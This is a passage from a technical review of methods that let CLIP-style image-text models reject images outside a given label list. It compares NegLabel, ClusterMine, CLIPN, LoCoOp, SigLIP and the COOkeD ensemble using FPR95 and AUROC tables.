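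NegLabel's average advantage over MCM disappeared with the larger model. The collections differ from those in the earlier table, but three appear in both. On plants, NegLabel still reduced FPR95 from 16% to 2% with ViT-H. On OpenImage-O, it reduced FPR95 from 41% to 29% with CLIP-B/16 but increased it from 17% to 26% with ViT-H. On NINCO, it improved the smaller model's result by more than ten points but made the larger model's about a point worse.

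ClusterMine isn't always better either. With CLIP ViT-B and images similar to ImageNet's categories, its average FPR95 was 61.3%, compared with 67.5% for AdaNeg, a version of NegLabel that updates its negative labels as test images arrive. With dissimilar images, ClusterMine's FPR95 was 38.8% and AdaNeg's was 17.3%. Adaloglou and colleagues took AdaNeg's results from the AdaNeg paper.

ClusterMine also gives the user less direct control over which categories are accepted. It recovered 76% of ImageNet's category names from WordNet, but it also added hundreds that ImageNet doesn't use. Someone who wants to accept dogs but not wolves could end up accepting both if the sample images contain enough wolves. Adaloglou and colleagues measured rejection rather than classification accuracy, so their results don't show how well the mined names would work as labels.

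### Sketches and corrupted photographs

Negative labels had their most interesting effect when the listed images had a changed appearance. Adaloglou and colleagues repeated their ViT-H tests on such images with NegLabel, using 40,000 negative labels, and with ClusterMine. The table compares each method's average FPR95 with MCM's earlier results on the same six collections.

| Images to accept | MCM | NegLabel | ClusterMine |
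|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 35.22% | 35.31% | 25.26% |
| Newly collected photographs | 48.97% | 45.38% | 31.87% |
| Sketches | 55.74% | 40.29% | 30.94% |
| Artistic renditions | 68.28% | 41.42% | 37.50% |
| Difficult photographs | 76.80% | 56.32% | 42.57% |
| Corrupted photographs | 89.99% | 54.87% | 49.21% |

NegLabel and MCM are equally good on ordinary photographs, but NegLabel is 27 points better on renditions and 35 points better on corrupted photographs. Both use the same image encoder, so much of the apparent conflict between accepting renditions and rejecting new objects must come from MCM's score.

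A likely reason is that blur and unusual styles shrink all the differences between an image's text similarities. The best-matching name then stands out less from the average name, so MCM gives the image a lower score. NegLabel depends more on whether the listed names fit better than unrelated words, which they can still do for a blurred or cartoon dog.

The conflict remains, since ClusterMine's FPR95 is still nearly twice as high on corrupted photographs as on ordinary ones. These results also cannot show how much of the remaining error another score could remove.

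### Sensitivity to wording

These methods depend on words, so small changes in wording can affect their results. Lee and colleagues tested their own score, which resembles NegLabel's, by rewording the prompts for listed categories with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures while keeping the negative prompts fixed.

AUROC tended to fall as the new embeddings moved further from the original ones. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance accounted for roughly 18% of the variation and can't predict the effect of a new wording well on its own. The effect of negative prompt length varied by collection. Moderately long prompts worked best for rejecting plants, while longer prompts could make textures harder to reject.

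Lee and colleagues conclude that such methods tolerate image noise but are fragile when the text changes. They corrupted both the listed and the out-of-list images, whereas Adaloglou and colleagues corrupted only the listed ones, so their finding on noise seems to contradict the results for corrupted photographs above. If noise lowers both groups' scores equally, AUROC stays the same, even though a threshold chosen on clean photographs would reject more of the listed images. The methods are therefore less tolerant of noise than a stable AUROC suggests.

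### Training a model to say no

CLIPN adds a second text encoder to CLIP for phrases that describe what is absent from an image, such as "a photo with no dog". CLIP's original text encoder gets little training on such phrases because they rarely appear in captions. According to Adaloglou and colleagues, this kind of method needs extra data and training for the added text components.

For each name, the system can then compare the ordinary phrase with its negation:

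$$q_k = \frac{\exp(s_k^{\text{no}}/\tau)}{\exp(s_k/\tau)+\exp(s_k^{\text{no}}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the image's similarity to the ordinary phrase, $s_k^{\text{no}}$ is its similarity to the negation, and $q_k$ is the estimated probability that the k-th category is absent. If an image of a teapot has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.28 to "no dog", a temperature of 0.01 gives a 98% probability that there is no dog. The system can reject an image when $q_k$ is high for every plausible category. The ordinary text encoder can still choose the label, so accuracy need not change.

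In Ansari and colleagues' comparison, CLIPN had an average FPR95 of 39.39%, better than MCM's 52.59% but worse than NegLabel's 35.11%. It did slightly better than NegLabel on NINCO, with 66.51% against 68.70%. *COOkeD* omits CLIPN from its comparison because the researchers couldn't reproduce CLIPN's published results, so these figures need some caution.

LoCoOp instead learns the wording around the category names from a few labelled images per category. CLIP's image encoder also produces a vector for each small patch of an image, and LoCoOp uses these vectors to find the background. It treats a patch as irrelevant to the category if the correct name isn't among the patch's best matches. Training then pushes the predictions for that patch towards an even split across all the names.

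For example, the patches of sand and sea in a photograph of a dog on a beach are ready-made examples of things that aren't dogs. Using them could stop the learned prompts from associating dogs with beaches. But if "beach" were also one of the listed categories and the photograph were labelled only "dog", the method would wrongly learn to reject beaches.

LoCoOp's training resembles the penalty that made conventional networks worse at recognising noisy photographs. The risk of a similar loss may be smaller for LoCoOp because it adjusts only the prompts, not the two encoders. To test this, researchers would need to measure accuracy on images of listed categories, including both ordinary images and ones with a changed appearance.

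Training on a fixed set of categories can also harm recognition of other categories. In 2024, Zang and colleagues reported that image-text models fine-tuned for long enough without suitable regularisation overfit the known classes and get worse on unknown ones. Such a model might improve on the user's current list of categories but do worse when the user adds a new one.

### Judging each name separately

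SigLIP changes the original training instead of adding a remedy afterwards. Under its yes-or-no loss, known as the sigmoid loss, the probability that image $i$ and caption $j$ match is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(t\,s_{ij}+b))}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is their similarity and the model learns the scale $t$ and the offset $b$. If all of an image's similarities fall, all of its match probabilities fall too, whereas CLIP's softmax would stay the same. With $t=100$ and $b=-27$, for instance, "dog" would get 95% for the dog photograph and 5% for the teapot.

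However, the probabilities can't be used directly as confidence. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one matching caption and 32,767 mismatched ones. Even if the evidence makes a match 1,000 times more likely, the model should give it only about a 3% chance because the starting odds are so low. A user with five labels would need a different threshold.

In principle, then, SigLIP's raw similarities should be better for rejection than CLIP's. Miller and colleagues' results allow a rough check. For SigLIP they used the sigmoid score, which ranks images in the same order as raw similarity. The table gives AUROC when each photograph's correct label is missing.

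| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, raw similarity | AUROC, largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0% | Not reported |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 81.6% | 83.9% |

SigLIP's raw similarity does much better than CLIP's, but SigLIP is also much more accurate. It falls between the two models of similar accuracy. Both do better still with a softmax, so SigLIP has no clear advantage in practice. The models also differ in size and training data. Miller and colleagues used a base-sized SigLIP and the "huge" version of ImageBind, which may hide some benefit of the sigmoid loss. A proper test would train the same network on the same data with each loss.

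SigLIP's score is worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. With the full list of labels, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 70.2%, compared with 80.7% to 84.2% for the other five models. A high similarity to "husky" suggests that the label fits, but it doesn't show whether "malamute" fits almost as well. A softmax compares the labels with each other, so the score for "husky" falls when "malamute" is a close match.

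### Combining CLIP with trained classifiers

*COOkeD* combines three classifiers. One is a conventional network trained on labelled images, another is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and the last is ordinary zero-shot CLIP. For each label, the method averages the three probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(p_{\text{network}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{linear}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{zero-shot}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

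It predicts the label with the highest average probability and normally rejects an image if the averaged probabilities are too spread out, as measured by their entropy.

Averaging the probabilities for each label helps because models trained differently tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers are each 90% confident about an unfamiliar image but choose different labels. The highest average is then only a little over 30%, so their disagreement shows up as low confidence. Averaging each classifier's top score instead would still give 90%, and this method consistently gave the worst results in the tests.

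The table compares the combined system with its components, using a ResNet-18 as the conventional network and CLIP-B/16 as the image-text model. All four methods in the table use the largest probability as the rejection score.

| Test | ResNet-18 | Linear classifier on CLIP | Zero-shot CLIP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 69.23% | 74.61% | 67.01% | 77.26% |
| AUROC, NINCO | 77.66% | 76.92% | 75.06% | 82.22% |
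| Accuracy, changed images included | 48.77% | 61.94% | 59.22% | 64.67% |
| AUROC, NINCO, changed images included | 63.91% | 60.40% | 66.17% | 68.12% |
| Accuracy, 23 textures | 79.46% | 83.70% | 55.76% | 84.57% |
| AUROC, similar textures | 71.53% | 80.74% | 59.63% | 77.70% |

On ImageNet, the ensemble was better than each of its parts at both recognition and rejection. The linear classifier alone was better than the ensemble at rejecting similar textures, because zero-shot CLIP was weak enough there to lower the average.

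Training helped most where CLIP recognised the categories poorly. With a ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16, the ensemble's AUROC for images similar to ImageNet's categories was 76.3%, against NegLabel's 73.2%. For dissimilar images it was 93.5%, slightly below NegLabel's 94.7%. But for similar textures, the ensemble reached 79.4% and NegLabel 55.0%.

These gains come with a loss of the other kind of breadth, because two of the three classifiers can name only the categories they were trained on. Adding a category to those two means collecting labelled images and retraining them. Only the zero-shot classifier can use a new category name without retraining.

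*COOkeD* also tested an ensemble of three CLIP models of different sizes, which needs no labelled images and accepts any new list of class names. On ImageNet, it had 74.0% accuracy and an average AUROC of 83.3%. The ensemble trained with labelled images, which combined a ResNet-18 with the largest of the three CLIP models, CLIP-L/14, had 81.8% accuracy and 87.8% AUROC. When the images to accept included ones with a changed appearance, the CLIP-only ensemble had 69.2% accuracy and 74.8% AUROC. The trained ensemble had 73.7% accuracy and 75.2% AUROC, so its AUROC advantage fell from 4.5 points to only 0.4.
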